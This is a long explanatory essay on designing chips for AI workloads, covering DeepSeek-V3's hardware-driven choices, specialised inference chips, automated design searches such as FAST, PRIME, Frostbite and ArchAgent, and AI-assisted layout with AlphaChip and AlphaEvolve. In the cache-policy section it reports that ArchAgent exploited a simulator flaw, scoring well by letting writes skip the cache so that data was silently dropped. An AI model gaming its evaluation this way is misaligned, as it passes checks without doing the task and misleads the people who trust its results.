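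Part of this method does rest on an algebraic identity. If c is the compressed vector and W is the matrix that would expand it into a key, then the score q · (Wc) equals (Wᵀq) · c. The chip can transform the query once and compare it directly with the compressed vectors, so it never needs to expand the keys (apart from a small part of each key that encodes position). A restricted designer who received the finished model could find this shortcut, but could not have known beforehand that a network could learn to compress its keys and values so far and still work well.

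The change also affects what kind of chip the model needs. All 128 heads of DeepSeek-V3 read the same compressed vector, so in decode the chip does roughly 240 operations per byte of cache. That is slightly above the 208 operations per byte at which arithmetic, rather than memory bandwidth, starts to limit Rubin for 16-bit numbers. An engineer who had studied only Llama would have planned for more bandwidth, but DeepSeek's attention would also have needed more arithmetic.

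### DeepSeek-V3 and the H800

DeepSeek designed several other parts of the model to suit its hardware. It trained DeepSeek-V3 on 2,048 NVIDIA H800 GPUs. The H800 is a version of the H100 made to comply with export rules, and its links to neighbouring GPUs run at 400 gigabytes per second instead of 900. The GPUs sit in groups of eight called nodes. In practice, DeepSeek's engineers could send data at about 160 gigabytes per second within a node but only about 40 between nodes.

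DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token to 8 of its 256 experts, plus one that all tokens share. If each of those 8 were on a different node, the token would need 8 slow transfers between nodes. The engineers therefore put 32 experts on each of 8 nodes and let each token use experts on at most 4 of them. The token crosses to each node once, and the faster links inside the node carry it to the right GPUs. This halves the slow traffic in the worst case. A hardware engineer would know that the slow links were the problem, but limiting the choice of experts changes the network's outputs, so the team had to check the effect on accuracy. As with its other changes, the team tested this rule on small models first, because trying every option at full size would have cost too much.

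DeepSeek also gave the model a small extra module that predicts the token after the next one. The main model checks the prediction while it produces its next token, so a correct prediction yields two tokens for about one reading of the weights. The predictions are right 80 to 90 percent of the time, and Zhao and colleagues report 1.8 times as many tokens per second. Processor designers have long used the same technique, doing work early based on a prediction and discarding it if the prediction was wrong, but DeepSeek's predictions come from a part of the network that somebody had to design and train.

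DeepSeek tried compressing the data that GPUs send one another with LogFMT, a number format that stores logarithms. In tests on models with about 7 billion weights, an 8-bit version of LogFMT was more accurate than the standard 8-bit formats. But the GPUs were slow at logarithms and exponentials, and converting the numbers could add 50 to 100 percent to communication time. DeepSeek therefore dropped the format and suggested that chip makers build compression circuits into future hardware.

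Zhao and colleagues also asked for matrix units that keep more precise running totals and handle scale factors themselves. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips now handle scale factors this way. The team also wanted a separate processor to manage network traffic, which had occupied up to 20 of each H800's processing blocks during training. A restricted designer could build any of these from a short specification, but DeepSeek's engineers had to train a large model and find out what slowed it down before they could write the requests.

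A designer could work out some of the paper's other advice to chip makers from message sizes, using only arithmetic. Suppose each device holds one expert and handles 32 tokens at a time. Each token goes to nine experts as about 7,000 one-byte numbers, and the results come back at two bytes each. Over a link of 50 gigabytes per second, this takes 32 × 9 × 7,000 × 3 bytes / 50 gigabytes per second = 121 microseconds. DeepSeek runs two batches in alternation, so each of the 61 layers takes at least twice that long, for a total of 14.8 milliseconds per token, or 67 tokens per second. With a link of 900 gigabytes per second, the limit would be about 1,200 tokens per second. Both rates are theoretical upper bounds.

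### Separate hardware for prefill and decode

According to Ma and Patterson, nobody had designed a GPU or TPU solely for language-model inference as of January 2026. Chip makers had mostly scaled down their training systems, which suits prefill but not decode. Operators can still run prefill and decode on separate groups of ordinary chips, as DeepSeek does, but they then have to send the cache from one group to the other. At 50 gigabytes per second, this would take 1.3 seconds for Llama's 66-gigabyte cache and 0.18 seconds for DeepSeek-V3's 9-gigabyte cache, so changing the model to shrink its cache also makes it easier to split the work between groups of chips.

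More specialised chips soon followed. In December 2025, NVIDIA agreed to license inference technology from the chip company Groq in a deal reportedly worth $20 billion, and the following March it unveiled an inference chip called Groq 3, according to SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026). Google also announced TPU 8i, with its tripled on-chip memory, in 2026.

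Engineers at Groq and Cerebras understood the bandwidth problem but did not foresee how large language models would become. Both companies tried to avoid slow external memory by filling large chips with SRAM, the fast memory that processors use for data they need immediately. Ma and Patterson consider this a plausible plan for a decade ago, but language models soon outgrew the on-chip memory, and both companies had to add external memory.

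Ma and Patterson argue that researchers should now work on memory and networks more than on arithmetic. From 2012 to 2022, the 64-bit arithmetic speed of NVIDIA's GPUs rose 80-fold, while their memory bandwidth rose only 17-fold. The price per gigabyte of high-bandwidth memory also rose by about 35 percent between 2023 and 2025.

The first proposal is to stack flash memory the way manufacturers now stack high-bandwidth memory. A stack would hold 512 gigabytes instead of 48 and supply data just as fast. But flash takes microseconds to respond and wears out with repeated writing, so it suits a model's fixed weights but not the key-value cache, which changes with every token. Another proposal is to put processors on separate chips close to the memory, which could provide two to five times as much bandwidth per watt. A related approach stacks memory and processor vertically. Stacked chips are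 hard to cool, but decode needs so little arithmetic that the processor could run slowly and produce less heat. The last proposal is to shorten network delays, which matter because decode sends small, frequent messages.

Almost all the reasons for these proposals would appear in a workload description, which would show that the weights never change, the chip does little arithmetic per byte, and the messages are small. The exception is Ma and Patterson's suggestion that if a message arrives late, the system might use made-up data or an earlier result instead, provided the answers remain good enough. That is safe only if somebody has tested how the model behaves with wrong data.

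The proposals also assume that most language models will not become diffusion models, which produce all the tokens of an answer together and then refine them in several passes. Ma and Patterson expect diffusion models to need more arithmetic, not more memory or faster networks. If most language models came to work this way, much of the hardware for decode would be designed to relieve memory and network limits when the main need was arithmetic.

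### Chips for one architecture or one model

Some companies have taken much more of this risk. Etched began in 2022 with a bet that transformers would dominate AI and that a chip made for them would run them more efficiently, according to its investor Kleiner Perkins. The company later widened its aim to inference in general. In *Frontier Inference Clusters* (2026), Etched describes two main technologies, neither of which is specific to transformers. One runs the arithmetic circuits at less than half the usual voltage to limit the heat that forces other chips to slow down. The other is a pool of fast memory that all the chips in a cluster share.

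A restricted designer could plausibly have come up with both, given a record of what the machines had to run. Etched had such a record, as it says it ran terabytes of production traffic patterns through its simulator. It also says it made design decisions with leading AI companies, so its engineers had more help than the record alone.

Etched claims that its chips can run very large mixture-of-experts models at over 80 percent of peak speed, while other chips often sustain less than half. Its announcement includes no benchmark results to support this. *AI chip start-up Etched raises $700m at $21bn valuation* (2026) reports that the company shipped its first rack in July 2026 to the trading firm Jane Street, which also led a $700 million investment in Etched. Jane Street uses the machine in production, but it also has a financial interest in Etched's success. Etched has more than $1 billion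 in customer contracts. Its clusters already run some models that are not transformers, according to StorageNewsletter's *Etched Raises $700 Million at a $21 Billion Valuation*, so the company has given up some of its original specialisation.

Taalas, a Toronto company founded in 2023, builds the HC1, a chip for one model, Llama 3.1 8B. The chip stores the model's weights in the pattern of its transistors, so it never fetches them from external memory. Taalas lists the chip at 53 billion transistors, which is fewer than 7 per weight, even counting the transistors that do other work. By comparison, ordinary SRAM uses 6 transistors to store one bit.

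Taalas reports that its HC1 chip generates about 17,000 tokens per second for a single user, 73 times as fast as NVIDIA's H200 at a tenth of the power. Taalas ran the H200 comparison itself, but the roofline bound makes the result believable. At 16 bits, the model's weights take up 16 gigabytes, and the H200 can read 4.8 terabytes per second, so it can generate at most 300 tokens per second for one user. The claimed ratio implies that it generated 233, which is within that limit. To match the HC1 with 16-bit weights, a conventional chip would need about 270 terabytes per second of bandwidth, 14 times as much as Rubin has. However, the test used only about 1,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, so it provides little evidence of performance on long texts, for which the key-value cache is much larger.

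Of all the AI chips described so far, the HC1 is the most specialised, yet its designers may have needed the least knowledge of machine learning. They needed the list of operations and the weights, both of which Meta had published. Machine learning knowledge matters more for deciding which model to build a chip for. The HC1 runs only Llama 3.1 8B, which was already 19 months old when Taalas announced the chip in February 2026. Customers can change the length of text it handles and add small sets of adjustable weights for fine-tuning (CNX Software, 2026), but switching to another model requires a new chip.

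To make replacement cheap, Taalas changes only two of the chip's more than 100 layers from one model to the next. The company says it can have a new design ready for the factory in about two months, not counting manufacturing. Model size is another obstacle, since a model as large as DeepSeek-V3 would need about 84 chips at the HC1's density. The next chip, HC2, is for models of about 20 billion weights.

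AMD completed its purchase of Taalas on 17 November 2026. The price was about $2.9 billion, of which up to $1.4 billion depends on certain conditions, according to 박 (2026), in *AMD, 3조8000억원 규모 탈라스 인수 완료…AI 추론 공략*, a report on the Korean news site iNews24. AMD plans to use Taalas's hardwired chips alongside its own Instinct GPUs, so customers could run a new model on the GPUs while they wait for a chip built for that model.

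## Automated design search against test programs

The designers in the earlier cases were people, who may have used knowledge of AI without mentioning it. In an automated search, a program adjusts a chip's dimensions to raise a score. The program itself contains no information about neural networks, so any that affects the design has to come from the test programs, the simulator, or the people who set up the search.

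### How a design search works

Engineers start with a template, a chip design with blanks for such things as the number of multipliers and the size of each memory. The search program then repeats four steps:

1. Propose values for the blanks.
2. Simulate the test programs on the resulting chip.
3. Score the chip, for example by its speed per watt, and reject it if it is too big or can't run the programs.
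4. Use the scores so far to choose the next values.

*A Full-Stack Search Technique for Domain Optimized Deep Learning Accelerators* (Zhang, Huda and colleagues, 2021) describes FAST, a Google system of this kind. Its template has 16 blanks, which allow about 10¹³ different chips. FAST also chooses how software schedules each operation and which intermediate results stay on the chip, which raises the number of possibilities above 10²³⁰⁰. Each experiment tried 5,000 designs, and each took between ten minutes and two hours to simulate.

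FAST can find a design that suits a particular network by comparing scores, without needing an explanation of why some designs score higher. EfficientNet-B7, a network that classifies images, relies on depthwise convolutions, which apply a separate small filter to each of the network's internal images. A 3 × 3 filter has nine weights, so it can occupy at most 9 of the 128 rows in one of the systolic arrays of Google's TPU v3. On that chip, depthwise convolutions accounted for 5 percent of the network's arithmetic but 65 percent of its running time. Because chips with smaller arrays scored better, FAST produced a design with 64 arrays of 32 × 32 multipliers in place of the TPU's four arrays of 128 × 128. Both chips have 65,536 multipliers, but the filter can fill 28 percent of the rows in a smaller array, compared with 7 percent on the TPU. The design also has four times as much on-chip memory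 and half the memory bandwidth. In simulation, the network used 61 percent of the chip's peak arithmetic speed, compared with 14 percent on the TPU.

The search sets how much of each resource the chip has. Arranging the parts on the silicon is a later step, for which Google has a separate AI system called AlphaChip.

### Three searches and their baselines

An earlier project gave its search much less freedom. Shi, Sakhuja and colleagues (2020), in *Learned Hardware/Software Co-Design of Neural Accelerators*, compared their designs with Eyeriss, a hand-designed accelerator, and allowed the search only as many arithmetic units and as much storage as Eyeriss has. The search could rearrange these resources by setting 12 parameters. Few combinations work, so the program needed an average of 22,000 random draws to find 150 valid ones. It then used Bayesian optimisation, a statistical method that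 predicts the score of each untested design, with a margin of error, and tries designs whose predicted score is either good or very uncertain.

Shi and colleagues measured the energy-delay product, the energy a task uses multiplied by the time it takes. The search improved it by 18.3 percent for ResNet (an image network), 40.2 percent for DQN (a network that plays Atari games), 21.8 percent for a multilayer perceptron, and 16.0 percent for a transformer. For DQN, much of the design change was in local storage. Eyeriss reserves most of its local storage for weights, but DQN used that space poorly, and the new design gave more of it to inputs and outputs.

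*Data-Driven Offline Optimization For Architecting Hardware Accelerators* (Kumar, Yazdanbakhsh and colleagues, 2021) describes PRIME, a system meant to avoid running new simulations for every design job. PRIME learns to predict a chip's speed from ten parameters, using records of old simulations deliberately limited to the worst designs in a random sample. It then searches for the chip with the best prediction. An ordinary predictor often greatly overestimates the speed of designs unlike any in its records, and a search will pick those overestimated designs. Kumar and colleagues therefore trained PRIME to make pessimistic predictions about unfamiliar designs.

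| | Learned co-design | FAST | PRIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware search space | 12 parameters | 16 parameters, about 10¹³ designs | 10 parameters, 452,760,000 designs |
| Simulations | 50 designs per run | 5,000 designs per experiment | Records of 557 to 7,697 working designs per network |
| Human-designed baseline | Eyeriss, with equal resources | TPU v3, moved to a newer manufacturing process | Edge TPU, Google's chip for small devices |
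| Gain when tuned to one network | 16 to 40 percent better energy-delay product | 3.7x throughput per watt on average | 2.69x speed on average, on a chip a third smaller |

All of these gains come from simulations. Google's simulated speeds were within about 8 percent of the real TPU v3's on average, and Zhang and colleagues also simulated the baseline so that any overestimate would apply to both it and the new designs.

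PRIME's average gain is also inflated by two speech networks, on which its chips beat Google's Edge TPU by more than ten times. Google's engineers designed the Edge TPU mainly for image classification, and on the three image classifiers it was made for, the gain was 1.85x. That is still large, but each of PRIME's chips had to run only one network.

PRIME also uses machine learning, since its predictor is a neural network. A designer without machine learning could not have built it, but could have used evolutionary search, which repeatedly alters a set of promising designs. Kumar and colleagues report that PRIME's chips were on average 1.54 times as fast as those from an evolutionary search. Almost all of this advantage came from the two speech networks, on which the evolutionary search stopped improving early. On the other seven networks, PRIME's average advantage works out at about 4 percent.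 So a designer without machine learning would usually have lost little, but on a difficult problem could have ended up with a chip six times slower.

### One network or several

A company rarely wants a chip for a single network. Zhang and colleagues used FAST to design a separate chip for each of five networks, and then one chip for all five. The separate chips averaged 2.8 times the TPU's throughput per watt, and the joint chip averaged 2.4 times. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the joint chip may be more profitable to build, because a company could use it in much larger numbers.

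The compromise reduced speed more for PRIME's nine networks, which have less in common. A chip designed for all nine was about 22 percent slower on average than chips designed for each, even though Kumar and colleagues allowed it over three times the area. U-Net, which outlines objects in images, was 71 percent slower because the joint design favoured memory. U-Net needs a lot of arithmetic and few weights, whereas the speech networks have many weights and do little arithmetic with each.

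### Networks the search had not seen

The search could test the joint chips on every network they would have to run, an advantage that real chips often lack. Kumar and colleagues also gave PRIME records for only seven of the nine networks. For the other two, U-Net and the speech decoder, it received only a short list of properties, such as the number of operations of each kind, the total arithmetic and the size of the weights.

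The resulting chip took 366 milliseconds on average across all nine networks, compared with 384 for a chip designed with records of all nine. The difference is probably due to chance, but the result suggests that leaving out the two networks did not make the chip much slower.

The list of properties may explain little of PRIME's success. In a separate test on the two missing networks alone, Kumar and colleagues simulated the 256 best designs that an evolutionary search had found for the seven known networks. The fastest was only 7 to 10 percent slower than PRIME's choice, depending on the area allowed, so chips tuned to the seven networks were already fairly good at the other two.

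PRIME had the same help at the end, since Kumar and colleagues simulated its 256 most promising designs on the missing networks before reporting the best. The speech decoder was also not very different from the seven networks, which included the matching encoder, almost identical in size and structure. U-Net was very different, with about four times as much arithmetic as any of the seven. But all nine networks date from before large language models and were small enough to run on a phone-sized accelerator, so the test can't show how well a chip tuned to one era's networks would run the next era's.

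### Frostbite and its held-out programs

In November 2026 Architect Labs, a start-up in Palo Alto, published a more ambitious search, in which AI agents designed a general-purpose processor called Frostbite, from the instruction set to the final layout. The company's earlier project, Redwood, used AI to build an accelerator from a given architecture. Although Frostbite is not an AI chip, it provides a rare direct comparison between programs the agents tuned the design for and programs they had never seen.

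According to TechSpot's *AI agents design new CPU architecture that's over 4x more efficient* (2026), people chose 25 test programs and let the AI agents use ten of them for tuning. The agents had no starting design, so they read research papers and chose interaction nets, an idea from 1990 that represents a program as a network of nodes. The processor runs the program by rewriting connected pairs of nodes. These rewrites never interfere with each other, so the chip can do many at once without the complex circuitry that ordinary processors use to find parallel work.

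The agents' first attempt failed. They wrote a 141-page specification, which the team deleted, and the first circuit design showed that many of the agents' numbers were physically impossible. After that, groups of agents proposed changes in parallel and tested each one on a fast software model of the whole chip. One result was a feature nobody had asked for, in which idle parts of the chip take work from busy neighbours and switch off when there is none to take.

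Frostbite did 6.02 times as much work per watt as the reference processor on the 10 tuning programs, and 3.83 times as much on the 15 held-out programs. The headline figure in Architect Labs' *Introducing Frostbite* (2026) is 4.59, the geometric mean over all 25 programs.

On a logarithmic scale, the share of the gain that carried over is

log 3.83 / log 6.02 = 0.583 / 0.780 = 75 percent.

The other 25 percent corresponds to a factor of 6.02 / 3.83 = 1.57, which Frostbite achieved only on programs its designers could test. If the two sets of programs are otherwise alike, most of the improvement came from running programs better in general, and a smaller but still valuable part came from fitting the chip to particular programs.

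The 75 percent depends heavily on the rival, though. Architect Labs calls it a "modern, silicon-proven superscalar CPU" but does not name it. TechSpot and *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims* (Downing, 2026) both describe it as an in-order core, the simple kind that phones use for background tasks. A processor can be both, because superscalar means that it starts several instructions at once and in-order means that it doesn't rearrange them. If the company had chosen a rival twice as efficient on every program, Frostbite's lead would have been 3.01x on the tuning programs and 1.92x on the others, and the share carried over would have fallen to 59 percent. The factor of 1.57 between the two leads would have stayed the same, so it is the more reliable figure.

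Even that factor may reflect more than tuning. The ten programs might contain more parallel work than the 15, and any chip based on interaction nets would then do better on them. Architect Labs could check this by running an early, untuned version of Frostbite on both sets. All the figures are the company's own, and the power estimates come from models because nobody has made the chip yet. Frostbite also can't run existing software, so programs must be rewritten in a new language, Vine, which may account for some of the gain or loss.

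### Cache policies that fit one kind of program

A study of a much smaller design problem suggests that the gain can also fail to carry over at all. When a processor's cache is full, a replacement policy determines what to discard to make room. The simplest common policy, LRU, discards whatever the program has gone longest without using. In *ArchAgent*, Gupta, Jain and colleagues (2026) had Google's language models write new policies as code, tested each on recordings of real programs, and fed the best back to the models for further changes. The recordings are workload descriptions that contain only instructions and memory addresses.

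The first target was SPEC 2006, a standard collection of test programs that researchers have studied for years. The best earlier policy, Mockingjay, made processors 7.0 percent faster than LRU did. After 18 days, ArchAgent had found a policy that made them 8.0 percent faster than LRU did. This was a 0.9 percent improvement over Mockingjay, which is small but typical of progress in the field.

Gupta and colleagues then let the system adjust 13 constants in the new policy separately for each program, as an owner could do on a finished chip. The average improvement over Mockingjay rose from 0.9 percent to 2.4 percent, and one program gained 8.1 percent. Tuning the constants therefore added more to the average improvement than the new policy had on its own. But Gupta and colleagues measured the result on the same recordings the system had used for tuning, so some of the gain might disappear on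 other runs of the same programs.

Mockingjay won on SPEC, but on recordings from Google's data centres it made processors 9.5 percent slower than LRU did. It had also done well when its designers tested it on SPEC with several processor cores, so the larger number of cores in the Google test doesn't explain the failure. Gupta and colleagues attribute it to the programs, which have many threads and long chains of routines calling one another. Mockingjay uses the instruction that fetched a piece of data to predict how soon the program will need that data again. In a large program, one copying routine may move both small tables that the program soon needs again and huge files that it reads once. A prediction based only on the instruction averages the two cases and is wrong for both.

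Given these recordings, ArchAgent took two days to produce a policy that beat LRU by 8.2 percent, compared with 2.9 percent for SHiP, the best earlier policy on this workload. The new policy keeps little of Mockingjay and learns from each access to the cache, whereas SHiP waits until data leaves the cache. A designer who had studied only SPEC would not have known that this change was needed.

The system also exploited a flaw in the simulator. An early policy seemed to beat Mockingjay by 3 to 4 percent because it let some writes skip the cache. The simulator did not support this, so it dropped the data instead of sending it to main memory, which saved a lot of time. The simulator tracks only instructions and addresses and never checks whether the program's answer is right. An executable reference would have revealed the error, because the processor would have read back the wrong data.

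### Who chose the template and the tests

People who knew the field set up all of these searches, so the results may depend partly on their knowledge. Janapa Reddi (2026), in *Architecture 2.0*, argues that computer architects increasingly design the loop that produces and evaluates chips, as well as the chips themselves. On that view, people supply the expertise by choosing the template, the score and the tests, and the program carries out the search.

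FAST partly supports this. Before writing the template, Zhang and colleagues profiled EfficientNet and the language model BERT on TPU v3, found what slowed the models down, and made sure the search could fix it. They also devised a method for deciding which data to keep on the chip between operations. Without it, the large design for EfficientNet-B7 would have had 1.9 times the TPU's throughput per watt instead of 4.3 times.

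But this was mostly knowledge of hardware. Anyone with a profiler can see that 5 percent of the arithmetic takes 65 percent of the time, and keeping data on the chip helps regardless of what the data represents. The template combined grids of multipliers, memories and vector units from existing accelerators. A restricted designer could have assembled something similar from a workload description, more easily if its makers had counted papers on accelerators as hardware and left them in its training data. Shi and colleagues also wrote expert knowledge into their search, but their examples concern the hardware, such as the ratio between the dimensions of the multiplier grid and those of the shared memory.

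The experts' guesses were not always useful, either. Zhang and colleagues added an option to FAST's search for computing softmax with a running maximum and sum, the method that FlashAttention builds on. This option gave no benefit in the search once intermediate results could stay on the chip.

ArchAgent's language models had more help than a numerical search gets. *ArchAgent v2* (2026), a follow-up on fetching data in advance, reports that the first system's prompts described the model as an expert architect, explained the simulator and set a limit on storage. Gupta and colleagues also supplied Mockingjay's code as a starting point, because the search progressed more slowly from simple policies, and they checked by hand that the final policies would work in real hardware. Frostbite's agents had no template, which weakens the objection in their case, but they could read the literature. Neither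 project withheld any field of knowledge from its models.

Knowledge of AI matters more in choosing the test programs. The FAST design for EfficientNet-B7 needs only 448 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth, half as much as TPU v3, because its 128 megabytes of on-chip memory hold so much of the network's data. A large language model has far too many weights to fit there, so by the roofline bound the new chip would produce tokens for a single user at about half the TPU's speed. Zhang and colleagues, who knew the field well, chose EfficientNet as an important production model in 2021. As with Google's forecasts for its TPUs, expertise did not remove the risk of tuning a chip to the wrong programs, but any designer can reduce that risk by tuning to a varied set, as in the joint designs.

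The score also limits what a search can find. FAST left the networks' results unchanged, which ruled out shorter number formats that Zhang and colleagues say would bring further gains. They expected that extending FAST to alter the networks would be simple. The score would then have to include a test of accuracy, and each proposed change to a network might require training before it could be scored.

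## AI that optimises chip layout and circuits

After architects settle what a chip will compute, engineers decide where its parts go and how to build each circuit. FAST and ArchAgent needed test programs because they searched for better architectures, but software that improves a layout or a circuit mostly needs only the design and a way to measure it. AI systems already do some of the layout and circuit work for Google's TPUs.

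### Floorplanning

Engineers divide a large chip into dozens of blocks. A block can contain a few hundred large components called macros, many of them memories, and millions of small logic gates. A file called a netlist records which components connect to which. Floorplanning means choosing positions for the macros so that the wires are short and fit in the space available. Long wires use more energy and delay signals, and the slowest signal limits how fast the chip can run. If too many wires have to cross one area, it becomes congested and some have to take detours.

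Placement software estimates the length of a wire by drawing the smallest rectangle that contains all its endpoints and adding the rectangle's width and height. For endpoints in the grid cells (1, 1), (4, 2) and (3, 5), the rectangle is 4 cells wide and 5 tall, so the estimate is 9. Moving the component at (3, 5) to (3, 3) reduces the estimate to 7.

This calculation is the same for a neural network chip and a weather-modelling chip. The workload matters slightly, because a wire uses energy mainly when its signal changes. Engineers can measure how often each wire's signal changes by simulating the chip on typical inputs, without knowing what the inputs mean.

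### How AlphaChip places components

Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues (2020), in *Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the Google system now called AlphaChip. It is a neural network that learns floorplanning by trial and error:

1. It places the macros one at a time, largest first, on a grid that averages about 30 rows and 30 columns. It may not use a cell that would become more than 60 percent full.
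2. A simpler program then places the logic gates in a few thousand clusters, treating the wires as springs that pull connected parts together.
3. The layout receives a score of −(wire length + 0.01 × congestion), where congestion is the average for the most crowded tenth of the grid.
4. Training adjusts the network to make choices that led to high scores more likely.

AlphaChip receives the netlist, the size and type of each component, the dimensions of the block, and the number of wires that the manufacturing process allows in each area. It does not receive a program or a description of a neural network. Before working on a new block, it trains on older ones. According to Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design*, these include memory controllers and the circuits that carry data around the chip, which most large chips need.

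The score omits some things that experts consider. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) mentions power delivery and electrical characteristics, for example. But these are hardware topics, which a restricted designer would know about.

Mirhoseini and colleagues compared AlphaChip's layouts of five TPU blocks with those made by Google's engineers. The engineers had refined theirs over several weeks, while AlphaChip took less than six hours per block. The percentages below are calculated from the published measurements.

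| TPU block | Wire length | Area | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.3% | +0.1% | −4.0% |
| 2 | −6.1% | −16.3% | −12.1% |
| 3 | +0.3% | −0.2% | −2.8% |
| 4 | −2.3% | −0.5% | +1.8% |
| 5 | −3.7% | −0.6% | +1.5% |
| All five | −2.8% | −2.6% | −3.8% |

Most of the power saving came from block 2. On the other four together, AlphaChip saved only about 0.9 percent.

Google has since used AlphaChip more widely. *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024) lists 10 AlphaChip layouts in TPU v5e, 15 in TPU v5p and 25 in Trillium, the next generation. The Decoder reports that AlphaChip's wires were 3.2 percent shorter than human experts' in TPU v5e and 6.2 percent shorter in Trillium. Google also used seven AlphaChip layouts in Axion, a general-purpose processor, and the phone-chip company MediaTek has adapted the method for its own products.

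### The dispute over AlphaChip

Researchers outside Google doubt that AlphaChip is better than older methods. In *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023) compared it with human layouts, commercial software and simulated annealing, which makes random changes to a layout and mostly keeps the ones that help. An early version of their study favoured the older methods. Goldie and colleagues replied that the critics had skipped AlphaChip's practice stage, used too little computing power, stopped training too early, and tested it on designs for outdated manufacturing processes. They added that *Nature*, which published the AlphaChip paper in 2021, had investigated the complaints and upheld the work.

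Cheng and colleagues then repeated the tests with Google's own pre-trained model, longer training and some 7-nanometre designs. Simulated annealing still produced shorter wires in seven of nine cases, although AlphaChip had better total negative slack, a measure of how badly signals miss their deadlines, in six of the nine. Outsiders can't check Google's results on TPU blocks because the designs are confidential. Google's growing use of AlphaChip is good evidence that its engineers find it helpful, but the public tests give little reason to think that it beats annealing in general.

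The dispute matters here because AlphaChip relies on machine learning, so a restricted designer could not have built it. Such a designer could still use simulated annealing, which dates from 1983 and involves no machine learning. If the critics are right, annealing would produce layouts at least as good as AlphaChip's with much less computing. On one processor design, annealing took 896 CPU-hours and AlphaChip took the equivalent of 21,507. If Google is right, annealing would produce worse layouts. In tests by Mirhoseini and colleagues, its wires were 14.4 percent longer than AlphaChip's on average, and congestion was 24.1 percent higher.

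### Removing bits from a TPU circuit

AlphaEvolve, another Google system, has changed the circuitry inside a TPU. Like ArchAgent, it uses language models to rewrite code and builds on the versions that score best. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that the system rewrote the RTL of an arithmetic circuit for matrix multiplication, removing unnecessary bits from a design that engineers had already heavily optimised.

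Google has not disclosed which bits these were, but an example shows how a bit can be unnecessary. The largest unsigned 8-bit number is 255, so the largest product of two such numbers is 65,025. Adding 256 of these products gives at most 16,646,400, which fits in 24 bits. If a circuit stored the total in 32 bits, the top eight would always be zero, and an engineer could remove them without changing the result.

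Removing the *lowest* eight bits would change a total of 1,000,003 to 999,936, an error of less than 0.01 percent. A neural network would probably work just as well, but only an accuracy test could confirm it. The saving AlphaEvolve found required no such test, because the new circuit had to produce the same results as the old one.

Google says that such a proposal must pass "robust verification methods" to confirm that the circuit still functions correctly, but it does not name the methods. Engineers can test a small circuit on every input. For example, a circuit that takes two 8-bit numbers has only 65,536 possible inputs. Two 32-bit numbers have about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ combinations, which would take nearly 600 years to test at a billion per second, so engineers use software that proves mathematically that two circuits are equivalent. Testing only a sample of inputs provides weaker evidence than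 a proof. Shen, Huang and Dong (2026), in *Large Language Models for AI Infrastructure*, warn that passing tests does not guarantee that AI-written hardware or software is correct in general.

In May 2025 Google said it had integrated the change into an upcoming TPU. A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) quoted Jeff Dean as saying that a circuit design from AlphaEvolve, "so counterintuitive yet efficient", had gone into the silicon of the next-generation TPUs. By then Google was using AlphaEvolve regularly in TPU design. Google has not published how much area or power the change saved. The saving may be small, because the standard software that turns RTL into logic gates also removes redundant circuitry.

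AlphaEvolve's better-known speedups were in software for AI models. It made one matrix multiplication routine in Gemini, Google's language model, 23 percent faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1 percent. It also made an implementation of FlashAttention up to 32.5 percent faster. To get these gains, someone had to know which routines AI models spend their time on and what sizes of matrix they use, but this knowledge wasn't needed to remove unused bits from a circuit.

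### OpenAI's models and the Jalapeño chip

OpenAI has also used its language models in chip design, but has released fewer details. In June 2026 it announced Jalapeño, an inference chip developed with Broadcom, and said that its models had sped up "parts of the design and optimization process" (OpenAI, 2026). In August, OpenAI's *Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) added that AI had helped optimise the chip's arithmetic circuits, which let the team fit in more computing power without delaying the schedule. OpenAI did not give the size of this gain or say whether the optimised circuits produce exactly the same outputs as before.

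OpenAI reports that Jalapeño does 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt as comparable NVIDIA systems at peak throughput, based on the chips' rated power. Better arithmetic circuits probably explain only a small part of this gain. OpenAI mainly credits the architecture, which is designed around language models and keeps data such as the key-value cache close to where the chip needs it. OpenAI's researchers closely advised the hardware team, so the architecture is an example of co-design.

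The AI models may have contributed more by saving time. Jalapeño went from initial design to tape-out, when the finished design goes to the factory, in nine months. Tom's Hardware puts the usual time at one and a half to two years, but notes that Broadcom also saves time by reusing circuitry from earlier chips. According to All About Circuits, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told CNBC that the amount of time the models saved "was very surprising to us".

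As Mirhoseini and colleagues argued in 2020, a faster schedule makes it easier to match a chip to its workload because the architects don't have to forecast as far ahead. If layout and checking take a year less, the architects can wait a year longer to decide how much memory to include or which number formats to support. A restricted designer could therefore help a chip suit AI better just by doing routine engineering quickly, while people who understood AI made those decisions.

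### How large the gains are

Published figures suggest that improvements that leave a chip's outputs unchanged each reduce power use by a few percent. AlphaChip's layouts of five TPU blocks used 3.8 percent less power than the engineers' layouts. Shorter wires do not reduce power proportionally, because the logic and memories use power too. In tests by Cheng and colleagues, commercial software's layout of one processor design had wires 34 percent shorter than AlphaChip's but used only 5 percent less power. On another design, wires 14 percent shorter saved 8 percent. By those ratios, Trillium's 6.2 percent reduction in wire length would save roughly 1 to 4 percent of the power used by the affected blocks.

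Xia and colleagues report in *High-Performance Arithmetic Circuit Optimization via Differentiable Architecture Search* that their automatically optimised arithmetic units reduced delay in AI accelerators by up to 6.59 percent. *VPR-Evolve* (2026) used AI agents to rewrite placement and routing software for FPGAs, chips whose circuits users can rearrange after manufacture. The new software reduced delay by up to 9.8 percent and wire length by up to 18.1 percent, but it improved a combined score, which also counted the software's running time, by at most 2.7 percent.

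If a designer cut a whole chip's power by 3.8 percent through layout and its delay by 6.59 percent through better arithmetic, the chip would do about 11 percent more work for the same energy and time (1/0.962 × 1/0.934 = 1.11). This estimate is generous because it combines the total from one study with the best case from another. It is close to the 10 percent that Hennessy and Patterson give for improvements to general-purpose processors, and far below the gains of 3 to 10 times they give for specialised hardware. About seven successive gains of 11 percent would match the doubling in peak speed that NVIDIA usually gets from halving the number of bits.

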